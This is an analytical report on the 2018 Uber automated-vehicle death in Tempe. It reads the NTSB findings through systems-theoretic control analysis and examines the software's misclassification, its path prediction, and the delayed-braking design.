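# The 2018 Uber automated-vehicle death in Tempe, read as a failure of control

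## What happened in Tempe, and what does a systems-theoretic reading look for?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task. Uber was still developing its ADS, and it paid a safety driver to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and the system, and take over when necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent twenty months investigating the death. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) covers the car's software and braking design, as well as the safety driver's phone, the company's management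 and Arizona's approach to testing.

### The crash

The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 SUV that Uber had fitted with a roof-mounted lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), eight radars, eleven cameras, and computers in place of the third row of seats. It was driving an 11.2-mile test loop that Uber's fleet had already covered about 50,000 times. At 9:58 p.m. it was on its second lap, northbound in the right-hand lane of North Mill Avenue, and the ADS had been in control continuously for about 19 minutes. It was traveling at about 45 mph (72 km/h), the speed limit there and the maximum Uber allowed in its Tempe tests.

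The road was dry and lit by streetlights. It looks darker in the car's video, where Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, but investigators who went to the site at the same hour over the following days found visibility considerably better than in the recording. Four nights after the crash, the police stationed an officer in dark clothes, with a bicycle, just off the median, and a colleague driving the same Volvo reported seeing her from 637 feet (194 metres) away. That colleague was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the figure is an upper limit on the distance at which an ordinary driver would have noticed her. Even so, the test makes darkness alone a poor explanation for the crash.

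Herzberg was crossing between junctions. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet to the north, and signs on the median prohibited crossing where she did. But the median also had a decorative brick path that looked like a footway, which the city later replaced with rocks. The ADS detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, but it never classified her as a pedestrian and did not register that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as its designers had intended. From about six seconds until about one second before impact, the safety driver was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). The car had slowed slightly, but only because its route turned right at the next junction. Herzberg died at the scene,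 and the safety driver was unhurt.

### The parties, and what the NTSB decides

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG), a division with more than 1,000 staff, designed the ADS and ran the tests. Its Tempe centre had 40 test cars and 254 safety drivers. Volvo built the car with a system that can brake automatically for a pedestrian, but Uber ATG set that system to switch off whenever the ADS was driving. The safety driver, a 44-year-old woman, had worked for Uber ATG since June 2017 and had completed the same route 73 times with the ADS in control.

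The state and federal governments stood above the company. Arizona's Department of Transportation was responsible for overseeing the tests, but the state did not require developers to submit a safety plan for approval before testing on public roads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, sets safety standards for vehicles in general. For automated driving, it had published guidance and invited developers to submit voluntary assessments of their own safety.

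The NTSB belongs to neither of these layers. It establishes facts, determines a "probable cause" and recommends changes, but cannot order anyone to make them. It does not assign blame. A federal regulation describes its investigations as having "no adverse parties", and a statute keeps its reports out of evidence in civil suits for damages. The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and included the shortcomings of Uber ATG and Arizona among the contributing factors. That finding does not determine who should pay or go to prison, but it does rank the causes, placing one person's conduct above the failings of the organisations around her. Systems-theoretic accident analysis departs from common practice on whether the causes of an accident like this can sensibly be ranked.

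### Chains of events and where they stop

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has spent much of her career arguing that the common way of explaining accidents, as chains of events, is too narrow. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) gives the example of a pressurised tank that bursts and throws out fragments after moisture corrodes and weakens its steel. An engineer could break this chain with thicker metal, a coating against moisture or a mesh screen around the tank, and Leveson accepts that this approach works well for a purely physical sequence. But suppose that the plant had planned to lower the pressure as the tank aged, and that managers short of money kept it high. Their decision contributed to the burst, but an analyst who traces only the physical events will miss it.

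The investigator also chooses where a chain of events starts. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, a release of toxic gas in 1984 killed about 2,000 people by conservative estimates. The company and the Indian government both blamed a worker who was washing out pipes when water leaked into a chemical tank. The maintenance department, not the worker, should have inserted a safety disk to back up the valves, but the maintenance sheet did not mention it. The company had also abolished the post of the supervisor who should have overseen the washing. Any of these could serve as the "root cause". Leveson thinks the search so often ends at an operator because operator error is a familiar explanation, the causes of a person's actions are hard to trace, and a cause higher up may embarrass the organisation.

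Leveson sees no better basis for separating direct causes from contributory ones, and she gives an NTSB investigation as one example of the harm this separation does. After a DC-10 airliner crashed at Chicago in 1979, the Board blamed a crack that maintenance work had caused. It left out a design error that let the slats, movable surfaces on the front of the wing, retract if something punctured the wing. The manufacturer therefore did not have to change the design, and she says the same flaw led to later accidents.

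The Tempe investigation avoided that mistake. The NTSB issued six recommendations on risk management and oversight to NHTSA, Arizona, Uber ATG and the association of state motor-vehicle administrators. Leveson's complaint seems to apply more to the label "probable cause" than to what the investigators did with their findings. But the headline finding reaches more people than the recommendations do, and readers who know only that finding will think the crash was mostly due to the operator's phone use.

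### Safety as a problem of control

The alternative draws heavily on the work of Jens Rasmussen, whose group at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory began by designing control and safety systems for hazardous industrial plants. Studying accident records led the group to widen its focus, first to the operators, then to the managers who set the operators' working conditions, and finally to legislation. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, concluded that safety is a control problem at each of these levels. Laws, company policies, plans and instructions pass down towards the hazardous process, and information about what is happening there has to pass back up. If either flow is poor, the people in charge are not in control of the process, regardless of the formal rules.

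Rasmussen also explained how control decays. Pressure to cut costs and the wish to save effort push everyday practice towards the limit of what is safe. Where a system has several layers of protection, somebody can breach one and see no ill effect, so the layers can wear away without anyone noticing. His example is the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. But the first officer, who normally stayed on deck to see them closed, had gone up early to keep to the schedule. Leveson adds that the captain had no indicator light showing whether the doors were open. Separate departments dealing with cargo, passengers, docking and the timetable had each made decisions that seemed reasonable locally but together made a capsize more likely.

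Rasmussen argued that without the final trigger in such a case, another trigger would very likely have released the accident at another time. This is a strong claim and hard to test. He supports it with disasters that investigators had already analysed, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, but a collection of disasters cannot show how many organisations drift in the same way for decades without killing anyone. The weaker claim, that an explanation ending at the trigger gives little help in designing a safer system, is easier to accept because it does not depend on what would have happened without the trigger.

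### The control loop

Leveson developed this outlook into an explicit model, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). Its basic concept is the safety constraint, a condition that must hold for the system to stay out of a hazardous state. In a chemical reactor, for instance, the pressure must never exceed a certain value. In STAMP, accidents result from inadequate enforcement of such constraints. A broken valve is one way enforcement can fail, so STAMP includes the failures that older methods look for and adds others.

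Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes enforcement as a feedback loop. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, issues control actions to the process it controls: open the relief valve, cut the heat. Sensors send back feedback, here the readings of pressure and temperature. The controller uses the feedback to update its process model, meaning whatever it takes to be true of the reactor at that moment, and it chooses the next control action on the strength of that model. (For a human controller the usual term is "mental model"; in software the process model may be no more than the values of a few variables.)

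The process model matters because a controller can act sensibly on a false one. In several major accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators commanded a valve to move and an indicator showed that it had moved when it had not. Leveson explains that the designers had wired the indicator to show that power had reached the valve, not the valve's position. A process model can also be wrong from the outset, through poor training or a software flaw, or go out of date because feedback arrives late or never.

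STPA, a method of hazard analysis that Leveson built on STAMP, has engineers take each control action in turn and ask how it could lead to a hazard. It recognises four ways. With the reactor's relief valve as the example, they are:

- The controller does not give the action when safety requires it. The pressure passes the limit and nobody opens the valve.
- The controller gives the action when it is unsafe to do so. Somebody opens the valve while people are working beside the vent.
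- The controller gives the action at the wrong time or in the wrong order. The valve opens, but only after the pressure has climbed beyond what it can relieve.
- The action lasts too long or ends too soon. The valve closes again while the pressure is still dangerous.

The last type applies only to actions with a duration, such as braking. None of the types describes a defect in the valve. A command can be safe in one state of the plant and lethal in another, so the analysis needs the plant's state as well as the list of commands.

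Control loops also form a hierarchy, called the control structure. A plant operator controls the reactor, a manager controls the operator through procedures, training and staffing, and a regulator controls the company through rules and inspections. Each level imposes constraints on the one below and depends on feedback from it, such as audits, incident reports and test results. Control can be inadequate at any level because nobody is responsible for a constraint, the commands are poor, the people below do not carry them out, or feedback does not reach the level above. Delay is also a problem, since a standard may take years to write while the technology it governs changes in months.

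An accident drawn this way has no natural first event. The investigator sets out the control structure instead of working backwards from the loss to a plausible culprit. For each controller, from the software to the regulator, the investigator asks what it should have enforced, what it did, and what conclusions its information supported. This procedure is called Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), and Leveson published a handbook for it in 2019.

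*What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) lists STAMP, CAST and Rasmussen's mapping technique, AcciMap, among four systems methods that safety researchers have widely used since 2000. Wide use does not validate these methods, and Leveson herself writes that very few scientific comparisons have been made between STPA and HAZOP, the hazard-analysis method most common in the process industry. It seems fair to treat a control analysis as a disciplined way of asking questions and to judge the answers case by case.

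### Accidents in which every part does its job

The two approaches differ most on what counts as a failure. In engineering, a component fails when it does not perform its intended function, as defined in its specification. Safety is the absence of unacceptable losses, and it is a property of the whole system. Every component can therefore meet its specification while the system still causes an unacceptable loss.

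The Mars Polar Lander is an example of what Leveson calls a component interaction accident. When the spacecraft deployed its legs during the descent, the movement produced spurious signals, which was normal and which engineers expected. The programmers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the descent engines while the craft was still in the air. Both the legs and the software worked, and Leveson points out that making either more reliable would have made no difference.

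An explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands in 2014 shows the same thing in a system that includes people and managers. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, a liquid hydrocarbon. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst in the reactor and produced gas. An automatic protection system then closed the line to the flare, which burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out. This trapped the gas, and the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could relieve it. Those devices and the protection system had all worked as designed. The operators had added heat when the reactor was already too hot, because they thought it was starting up too slowly and their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising.

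This stemmed from a process model shared by almost everyone, including designers and operators, in which ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown no reaction, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated them. Leveson notes that similar incidents had already occurred at other Shell plants, without an explosion. She asks why the people at Moerdijk had not heard about them, which an investigator looking for broken parts would have had no reason to ask.

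Whether a part has failed depends on how somebody wrote its specification, so one could object that a broader specification would make these accidents component failures. The lander's software failed if it was required to shut down the engines only on the ground, and the protection system at Moerdijk failed if its job was to keep the reactor safe. The objection is correct, but somebody still has to explain how the narrower specification got through design and review, and that is a question about the people who controlled the design. The objection has more force where nobody wrote a clear specification. On Leveson's definition, a component without any stated or assumed requirements cannot fail, since any behaviour would be acceptable, and that is an uncomfortable result for software whose job is to recognise whatever is on a road.

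The Tempe crash is harder to classify than the lander case. The ADS reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and it withheld braking as Uber ATG had designed it to. It also classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Whether that was a failure depends on what Uber ATG had required of the system, and the NTSB found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver more clearly failed to meet a specification, since Uber ATG forbade its drivers to use a phone at the wheel. But such a rule is a control action, and it has little effect unless someone checks whether drivers obey it. So for each cause of Herzberg's death, the question is whether it lay in a part that did not do what its makers or employers required, or in how other people and systems controlled that part.

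## Why did the software never predict the pedestrian's path?

The ADS tracked Herzberg from 5.6 seconds before the impact until the car hit her, but for most of that time it predicted that she would stay out of the car's lane. An automated car responds to an object only when it predicts that their paths will cross, since most of what is beside a road stays there. Uber's software made these predictions in several steps, and an error in one step carried over into the next.

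### From the sensors to the motion plan

Before testing on a route, Uber ATG drove a car along it manually, with the sensors recording, to map its lane markings, kerbs, signals and buildings. The ADS based its initial motion plan on this map, then adjusted the plan for anything else it found on or near the road. An Uber engineer's slides from QCon London (2018), a software conference held shortly before the crash, show the order of the modules, from sensors through perception to prediction. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report prepared before the final one, describes what happened at each step.

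The lidar covered all directions and had a range of more than 100 metres. The radars alternated between a narrow scan that reached 180 metres and a wider one that reached 65 metres. The forward cameras mainly supplied images for detecting vehicles and pedestrians and for reading traffic lights. The software combined readings from all three into a single picture of the surroundings. It gave some tracking methods priority over others and took account of how recent each observation was.

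The software then classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. The classification determined the object's typical goal. For a vehicle in a travel lane, for instance, the goal was generally to drive along that lane with the traffic. The software used this goal and the object's tracking history (its stored earlier positions) to generate several possible trajectories, which it updated with each new position. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the software changed the motion plan or began to avoid the hazard.

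A person's successive positions show her speed and direction, whatever label the software gives her. But this software used the label to determine which goal applied, and it stopped using her earlier positions when the label changed.

### The last 5.6 seconds

At the investigators' request, Uber ATG played back the sensor data from the crash, and the NTSB compiled a timeline from it. In the table below, "static" means the software predicted the object would stay where it was. The left through lane was next to the car's lane.

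| Seconds before impact | Classification (sensor) | Predicted path | In the car's way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | No |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static | No |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static | No |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the left through lane | No |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other (lidar) | Alternates between static and along the left through lane | No |
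| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Static | No |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left through lane | No |
| 1.5 | Other (lidar) | Static | Partly |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the car's own lane | Fully |

These labels come only from Uber ATG's data. Investigators found that the car's speed and movements in that data matched the records in Volvo's own modules, but they had no second source for how Uber's software had classified an object. The timeline reflects badly on Uber, which is some reason to trust it.

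The full timeline does not show the software gradually working out what was in front of the car. It changed Herzberg's label from bicycle back to "other" 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was less than 100 feet from her, and then to bicycle again. The NTSB's earlier *Preliminary Report* described a more orderly sequence, in which the software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, and then as a bicycle. A commentary on those findings, *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality*, notes that "unknown" is a common label for a first, distant detection.

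The sensors did detect the pedestrian. The lidar picked her up 0.4 seconds after the radar, at roughly the limit of its stated range, and the ADS kept tracking her until impact. In Leveson's terms, feedback reached the controller, but the controller built a wrong process model from it. The cameras' contribution is less clear. The analysis section of the NTSB's final report states that the lidar, radar and cameras detected an object 5.6 seconds before impact, but the timeline attributes that first detection to the radar and lists none by the cameras. Every label from 5.2 seconds before impact onwards came from the lidar. In the recording from the ADS's forward camera, she becomes visible only about two seconds before impact.

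The labels that kept changing all came from the lidar, and the software never settled on "pedestrian". The timeline therefore does not support the explanation in *Fast or Accurate?* (Cooper and Levy, 2022), a legal article on how automated cars trade accuracy against speed of decision. The article attributes the crash to conflicting sensor readings about whether a pedestrian was there, which it says were resolved only after the car had hit her.

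Cooper and Levy's remedy is more persuasive than their diagnosis. They argue that an automated car needs to be able to reason about how inaccurate its picture of the road is. They think this car could probably have slowed down safely while it resolved the uncertainty, since no other cars were around. A label that changes several times in about a second is a sign of uncertainty, whichever sensor produces it, but the ADS did not treat the changes as a problem and reported no faults on the trip.

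### How one walk became a series of motionless objects

Three rules in the design governed what the software did with a label once it had one:

- When an object's classification changed, the software no longer considered its tracking history in predicting where it would go.
- An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated its current position as fixed. Unless that position was directly in the car's path, the object did not count as a possible obstacle.
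- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal of crossing the road. The software could still project a path from the person's observed velocity, but only while it continued to classify the person as a pedestrian.

The NTSB's measurements put Herzberg about 10 feet from the median kerb when the radar detected her and about 20 feet from it 1.7 seconds later, as she entered the left through lane. She was walking briskly, at a little under 6 feet (1.8 metres) per second. At that pace she needed about 2.3 seconds to cross the 13.6-foot lane, so she would enter the car's lane roughly 1.5 seconds before the car arrived. The software did find an object partly in the car's lane at that moment. Extending a straight line through these two positions would therefore have predicted the conflict nearly four seconds before the impact. Real sensor readings are noisier than this arithmetic, but the prediction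 did not require a sophisticated method.

The label change 2.6 seconds before impact shows why the software failed to predict Herzberg's path. She was then a little over halfway across the left through lane. The software had been switching her label between vehicle and "other", and now changed it to bicycle. Because the label was new, the software ignored the positions it had stored earlier. That left one position, which was not enough to calculate a speed or direction. The software predicted that the bicycle would stay where it was, in a lane the car was not using, so it did not change the motion plan.

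A tenth of a second later the label was still bicycle, so the object again had a short tracking history, in which Herzberg had moved about half a foot to the right. The software combined this history with the typical goal of a bicycle in a travel lane, which is to ride along the lane, and predicted that she would continue up the left lane beside the car. This prediction, too, kept her out of the car's way. The same two steps had occurred at 4.2 and 3.9 seconds, when the label was vehicle, and again while the label was switching. After each change of label, the software treated Herzberg as a new, stationary object, although she was walking steadily across the road.

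The loss of tracking history only partly explains the failure. Twice, the label stayed the same for about a second. Between 5.2 and 4.2 seconds before impact it was "other", and the software predicted no movement because it never predicted any for objects with that label. Between 2.6 and 1.5 seconds it was "bicycle". By the end of that period the software had a full second of positions, over which Herzberg had moved about six feet sideways, but it still predicted that she would follow the lane.

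The software seems to have given more weight to the goal it assumed for a bicycle than to the movement it observed. The NTSB cautions that path prediction relied on numerous factors beyond those it describes, so nobody outside Uber ATG can say how the software weighted the two. Keeping the object's tracking history each time its label changed might not have been enough to predict the pedestrian's path if the software still assumed that vehicles and bicycles would travel in the direction of their lanes.

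The treatment of "other" objects led to another error 1.5 seconds before impact. The software detected an unknown object partly in the car's lane, predicted that it would stay there, and planned to steer around it on the right. Herzberg was walking from left to right, so this plan would have taken the car towards the space she was about to enter. The plan remained usable for only 0.3 seconds.

Then the label changed to bicycle again. The object once more had no history, but the software assigned it the goal of traveling along its current lane, which was now the car's lane. The software predicted a collision only at this point, and the one-second delay in braking began. It still had not predicted Herzberg's path, because it treated her as a cyclist riding up the road ahead of the car.

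### The missing jaywalking goal

The software's lack of any provision for jaywalkers is the easiest of these design faults to understand, but some accounts have attributed too much to it. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the system could not classify an object as a pedestrian unless the object was near a crosswalk, which would mean that Herzberg's location alone ruled out the correct label.

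The NTSB's final report gives two accounts of how the software's lack of any allowance for jaywalkers contributed to its errors. The factual section attributes both the wrong labels and the wrong predictions to this omission, because the pedestrian was crossing away from a crosswalk. The analysis section connects the omission only to path prediction, explaining that the software could detect and identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking. It gives three joint reasons why the prediction failed: the software did not identify her as a pedestrian, it did not use the tracking history of objects whose classification had changed, and it could not assign a jaywalking goal. It attributes the misclassification only to the general difficulty of identifying objects.

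The analysis section's version fits the rest of the evidence better. The design allowed the software to project a path for someone away from a crosswalk, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. This would have been pointless if the software could never apply that label there. Location may still have influenced the label in some weaker way, for example by making "pedestrian" less likely where there was no crosswalk. The NTSB published too little about how classification worked to rule that out.

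Whether Herzberg's location influenced the label affects what would have helped her. If it had no influence, a jaywalking goal for pedestrians would not have helped her by itself, because the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It would have helped someone the software had recognised as one. If her location did influence the label, one omission contributed to both errors, and correcting it might have made more of a difference.

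Either way, Uber ATG must have known that people cross roads away from crosswalks. It used motorised dummies on a closed course to train safety drivers to look out for jaywalkers. Drivers told investigators that they "routinely" met jaywalkers while the ADS was in control, although the NTSB wrote "occasionally" in the analysis section of its report.

The evidence from the site itself was more mixed. That part of Mill Avenue had no sidewalks, and ten years of crash records listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries there. But over 24 hours in June 2018, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists on about 500 feet of that stretch. A nearby musical event probably raised the count, perhaps by a lot.

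Uber ATG thus recognised the hazard when it trained its drivers but did not give its software a way to anticipate it. A developer can reasonably test software that cannot yet handle jaywalkers, so long as something else reliably protects them. The NTSB reasoned similarly. It accepted that a system under development would have limitations but faulted the company for not adequately managing the risk that this one posed.

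### Which parts were learned?

The public evidence does not settle how much of its behaviour Uber's software learned from data, though such learning is often assumed in discussions of automated cars. The NTSB describes what the software did with labels, goals and histories, but does not state which parts engineers trained on examples and which they wrote as explicit rules. Its final report mentions machine learning only in general terms, as something that the development of such systems relies on.

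Uber ATG's own statements do not show which modules of the car that hit Herzberg used AI. In *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for ADS-equipped Vehicles Workshop*, Kenner (2019), the company's director of product safety engineering, listed the uncertainty of perception and the difficulty of identifying requirements for AI among the safety challenges of automated driving. That suggests that AI played some part in these systems, but the list concerns the whole field.

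A plausible guess is that a trained model produced the labels, since this is the usual way to classify objects from sensor data, and that engineers wrote the rules about tracking history, "other" objects and crosswalks. The NTSB describes those rules as features of the design, and they read like people's decisions. If this guess is right, learned software supplied the wrong labels and hand-written software turned them into wrong predictions. Anyone who calls the crash a machine-learning failure is relying on this guess.

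### What Uber changed, and how it tested the changes

Before Uber ATG returned to public roads in December 2018, it changed how the software predicted paths. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and used all of them, along with the goals associated with the current classification, to generate trajectories. It could also give a pedestrian outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. Uber ATG changed how the system combined sensor data as well. The NTSB notes that the company had planned some technical and operational changes before the crash, so not all of this was a response to Herzberg's death.

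When investigators asked what difference the changes would have made, Uber ATG ran a September 2018 version of the software on the sensor data from the crash. It reported that the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres (290 feet), 4.5 seconds before the time of the original impact. At that point on the night of the crash, the old software had labelled her "other" and predicted that she would not move. According to the company, the new version also predicted that she would cross into the car's path, and it would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact. The NTSB's final report states that braking then would have prevented the crash.

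The result shows that the sensors had collected enough information for software to recognise Herzberg in time. It is weaker evidence about which change mattered, because the September version contained alterations besides those the NTSB lists, and Uber ATG did not report testing the changes one at a time. Keeping the tracking history and adding a jaywalking goal would improve predictions of an object's path, but neither change, as the NTSB describes it, would correct a wrong label. The correct classification probably came from the new sensor fusion or from a change the company did not describe.

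The NTSB attributes the simulation results to Uber ATG and does not mention repeating the simulation. The company's engineers had known for months which crossing their software would have to handle, and a developer can improve performance on one known case without improving it much on others. A test on many crossings the engineers had not seen would have been better evidence that the software could now deal with jaywalkers, but the NTSB's account of the changes does not mention such a test.

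## Why did the car not brake when it expected a collision?

When the software first predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres (73 feet) from Herzberg and traveling at 43 mph. Braking as hard as the road allowed would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Two systems could brake without the driver. One was Uber's automated driving system (ADS), which was in control. Its designers had made it wait one second before responding to an emergency, and after that delay it would not brake hard if it could not prevent the crash. The other was Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking (AEB), which Uber ATG had switched off for automated driving.

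News reports have described two separate decisions in much the same words. Just Auto, drawing on the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported that Uber "had disabled emergency braking" in the car, while Carsales wrote that Uber had intentionally disabled Volvo's built-in system. The two decisions had different reasons and remedies, and the kind of evidence about their consequences also differs.

### Uber's rule for emergencies

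In ordinary driving, the ADS changed speed and direction gradually. Uber ATG defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk greater than 5 m/s³. Braking at 7 m/s² (0.71 g) slows a car by nearly 16 mph every second. Jerk is the rate at which braking builds up, and at 5 m/s³ the ADS needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to the hardest braking it was allowed.

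When the ADS detected an emergency, it began what Uber ATG called action suppression. For one second it withheld braking while it checked that the hazard was real and calculated a path around it. Uber ATG relied on the safety driver to take over during that second if the hazard was real, but the ADS gave her no signal that the second had begun. What happened next, if she had not intervened and the hazard remained, depended on whether the permitted braking could still prevent the collision:

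- If it could, the ADS braked, up to its limits.
- If it could not, the ADS sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It did not brake as hard as it was allowed to merely to make the impact less severe.

Under this rule, the ADS would seldom have braked hard in an emergency, and would never have done so for a real hazard that stayed in the car's path. By Uber ATG's definition, an emergency already required more braking than the limits allowed. A second later, a car traveling at 43 mph would be 19 metres closer, and an obstacle still in its path would be even harder to avoid. The permitted braking could be enough only if the danger had eased during that second, for instance because a pedestrian had stepped back or the software had revised its prediction.

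The NTSB does not state this consequence, but it follows from the rule described in the final report. It also makes the preliminary report's wording easier to defend. In that report, the NTSB quoted Uber as saying that emergency braking manoeuvres "are not enabled" while the computer is in control. This left out the one case in which the ADS could brake after the pause, but it was nearly right about what the design would do in a real emergency.

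### From the prediction to the impact

The emergency in Tempe began when the software's plan to steer around Herzberg became impossible. Neither its label for her nor its prediction changed over the next second, so the check that Uber ATG had built into the pause found no sign of a false alarm. The car slowed from 43.2 to 40.5 mph during that second, but only for its planned right turn.

The pause ended 0.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding Herzberg still required more braking than the limits allowed, so the ADS sounded its alert and planned a gradual slowdown. According to the NTSB, a slight communication delay makes it unclear whether the slowdown had started before the driver disengaged the ADS by taking the steering wheel. She pressed the brake 0.7 seconds after impact.

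The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit someone, too late for even an attentive driver with her foot over the brake pedal to respond. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is a research organisation funded by US car insurers. Its newsletter issue *Reality check* (2018) puts a driver's best-case reaction time at about one second.

### Why the designers wanted a pause

Uber ATG told investigators that it had introduced action suppression because of false alarms. An ADS under development sometimes detects a hazard where none exists, and the company did not want its cars to make extreme manoeuvres for no reason.

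This was a reasonable worry. IIHS drove a Tesla Model 3 for 180 miles with its adaptive cruise control on, and the car slowed unexpectedly 12 times, seven of them where trees cast shadows on the road. The slowing was mild, but an IIHS engineer warned that unnecessary braking could cause crashes in heavy traffic, especially if the car braked harder. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents while the ADS was driving, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say whether sudden braking by the test cars led to any of the 25.

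In STPA, Leveson's hazard analysis method, braking unnecessarily and failing to brake when necessary can both be unsafe control actions, and a rule that prevents one can cause the other. To judge whether Uber ATG balanced these risks sensibly, one would want to know how often its software raised false emergencies and how many of them cleared within a second. The NTSB publishes neither figure. It accepted that a momentary pause "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a developmental system. It objected mainly to combining the pause with a design that did not brake hard when the car could no longer avoid a crash.

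The concern about false alarms explains the one-second pause better than it explains the refusal to brake hard afterwards. An alarm that persists through a second of checking is more likely to be real than one that has just appeared, so the case for braking should be stronger after the pause. Yet Uber ATG's design responded to such an alarm with a gentle slowdown. Software that mistakes a shadow for an obstacle may keep making that mistake for a full second, and hard braking would then still be dangerous. But the company does not seem to have given investigators a separate reason for this part of the rule, beyond a general wish to make erratic behaviour less likely.

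After the crash, Uber ATG shortened the pause in stages, testing the effect along the way, and then removed it. It also allowed the ADS to brake hard even when braking could only soften an impact, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. The company reported no increase in false alarms or in hard braking caused by them. The NTSB records that these cars drove at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with software that Uber ATG had also changed in other ways. The results are good evidence that the later cars could do without the pause at low speed, but nobody seems to have tested whether the March 2018 software could have done without it at 45 mph.

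### How much difference the pause made

Autovista24's *Uber vehicles involved in multiple incidents before fatal crash* places the one-second delay at "the last possible moment the accident could have been avoided". If so, the decision to delay braking appears to have caused Herzberg's death. The rough check below uses the recorded speeds, but the arithmetic is this reference's own, not the NTSB's.

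When the pause began, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car had about 22.3 metres to go. It covered about 18.7 metres in the next second, as it slowed from 43.2 to 40.5 mph, and another 3.6 metres in the last 0.2 seconds. Suppose it had started to brake when the pause began, with no brake lag, and Herzberg had stood still in its path.

If the braking is constant, the car's speed *v* after a distance *d* is given by *v*² = *u*² − 2*ad*, where *u* is the starting speed and *a* the deceleration. With *u* at 19.3 m/s (43.2 mph), *a* at 7 m/s² and *d* at 22.3 metres, *v* is 7.8 m/s, or about 17 mph. If the braking builds up gradually, the speed lost after *t* seconds is half the jerk multiplied by *t*². Under Uber ATG's old limits, the car would have lost only 3.8 m/s in the 1.24 seconds before it reached Herzberg.

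| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching Herzberg |
|---|---|---|
| Old limits: up to 7 m/s², building at 5 m/s³ | 40 m | 35 mph (56 km/h) |
| Later jerk limit: up to 7 m/s², building at 20 m/s³ | 30 m | 23 mph (37 km/h) |
| 7 m/s² at once | 27 m | 17 mph (28 km/h) |
| All the road allowed (0.92 g) at once | 21 m | Stops with 1.6 m to spare |

The Tempe police determined that the car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that stretch of road. The actual impact speed was 39 mph.

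Removing the pause while keeping the old limits would thus have lowered the impact speed by about 4 mph. This slightly understates the reduction, because the car was already slowing for its turn. If the braking had built up from that deceleration, the car would still have hit Herzberg, but at about 30 mph. IIHS, discussing what an alert driver might have achieved, thought that an impact at 30 mph might have raised her chances of survival.

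Lifting the limits but keeping the pause would not have stopped the car in time either. When the pause ended, the car had 3.6 metres left, and braking at 0.92 g would have slowed it only to about 36 mph. The car might have stopped only if Uber ATG had removed both the pause and the limits, so it makes little sense to ask which of them alone caused the impact.

Removing only the pause would have achieved even less than the table suggests. Under the old limits, the car needed 40 metres to stop and had 22, so on these assumptions the ADS would have classified the crash as unavoidable and applied its rule against hard braking in such cases. It would have issued the alert and begun the gentle slowdown 1.2 seconds before impact. The alert would have been barely useful by then, since the best-case reaction time is about a second.

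The limit on jerk mattered more than the limit on deceleration. If braking had started from zero and built at 5 m/s³, it would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach the cap of 7 m/s², and the car would have hit Herzberg before then. Raising the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, as Uber ATG later did, lowers the impact speed in the table by about 11 mph with the cap unchanged.

Autovista24's claim about the last possible moment to stop is therefore close to correct as physics but misleading about what this car could do. Full braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have stopped the car with 1.6 metres to spare, a margin of less than a tenth of a second at the speed it was travelling. Brakes take time to build up pressure, and a lag of a quarter of a second would have meant an impact at about 17 mph. Under Uber ATG's old braking limits, the last moment to stop was about 2.2 seconds before impact, when the software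 was predicting that Herzberg would stay in the next lane.

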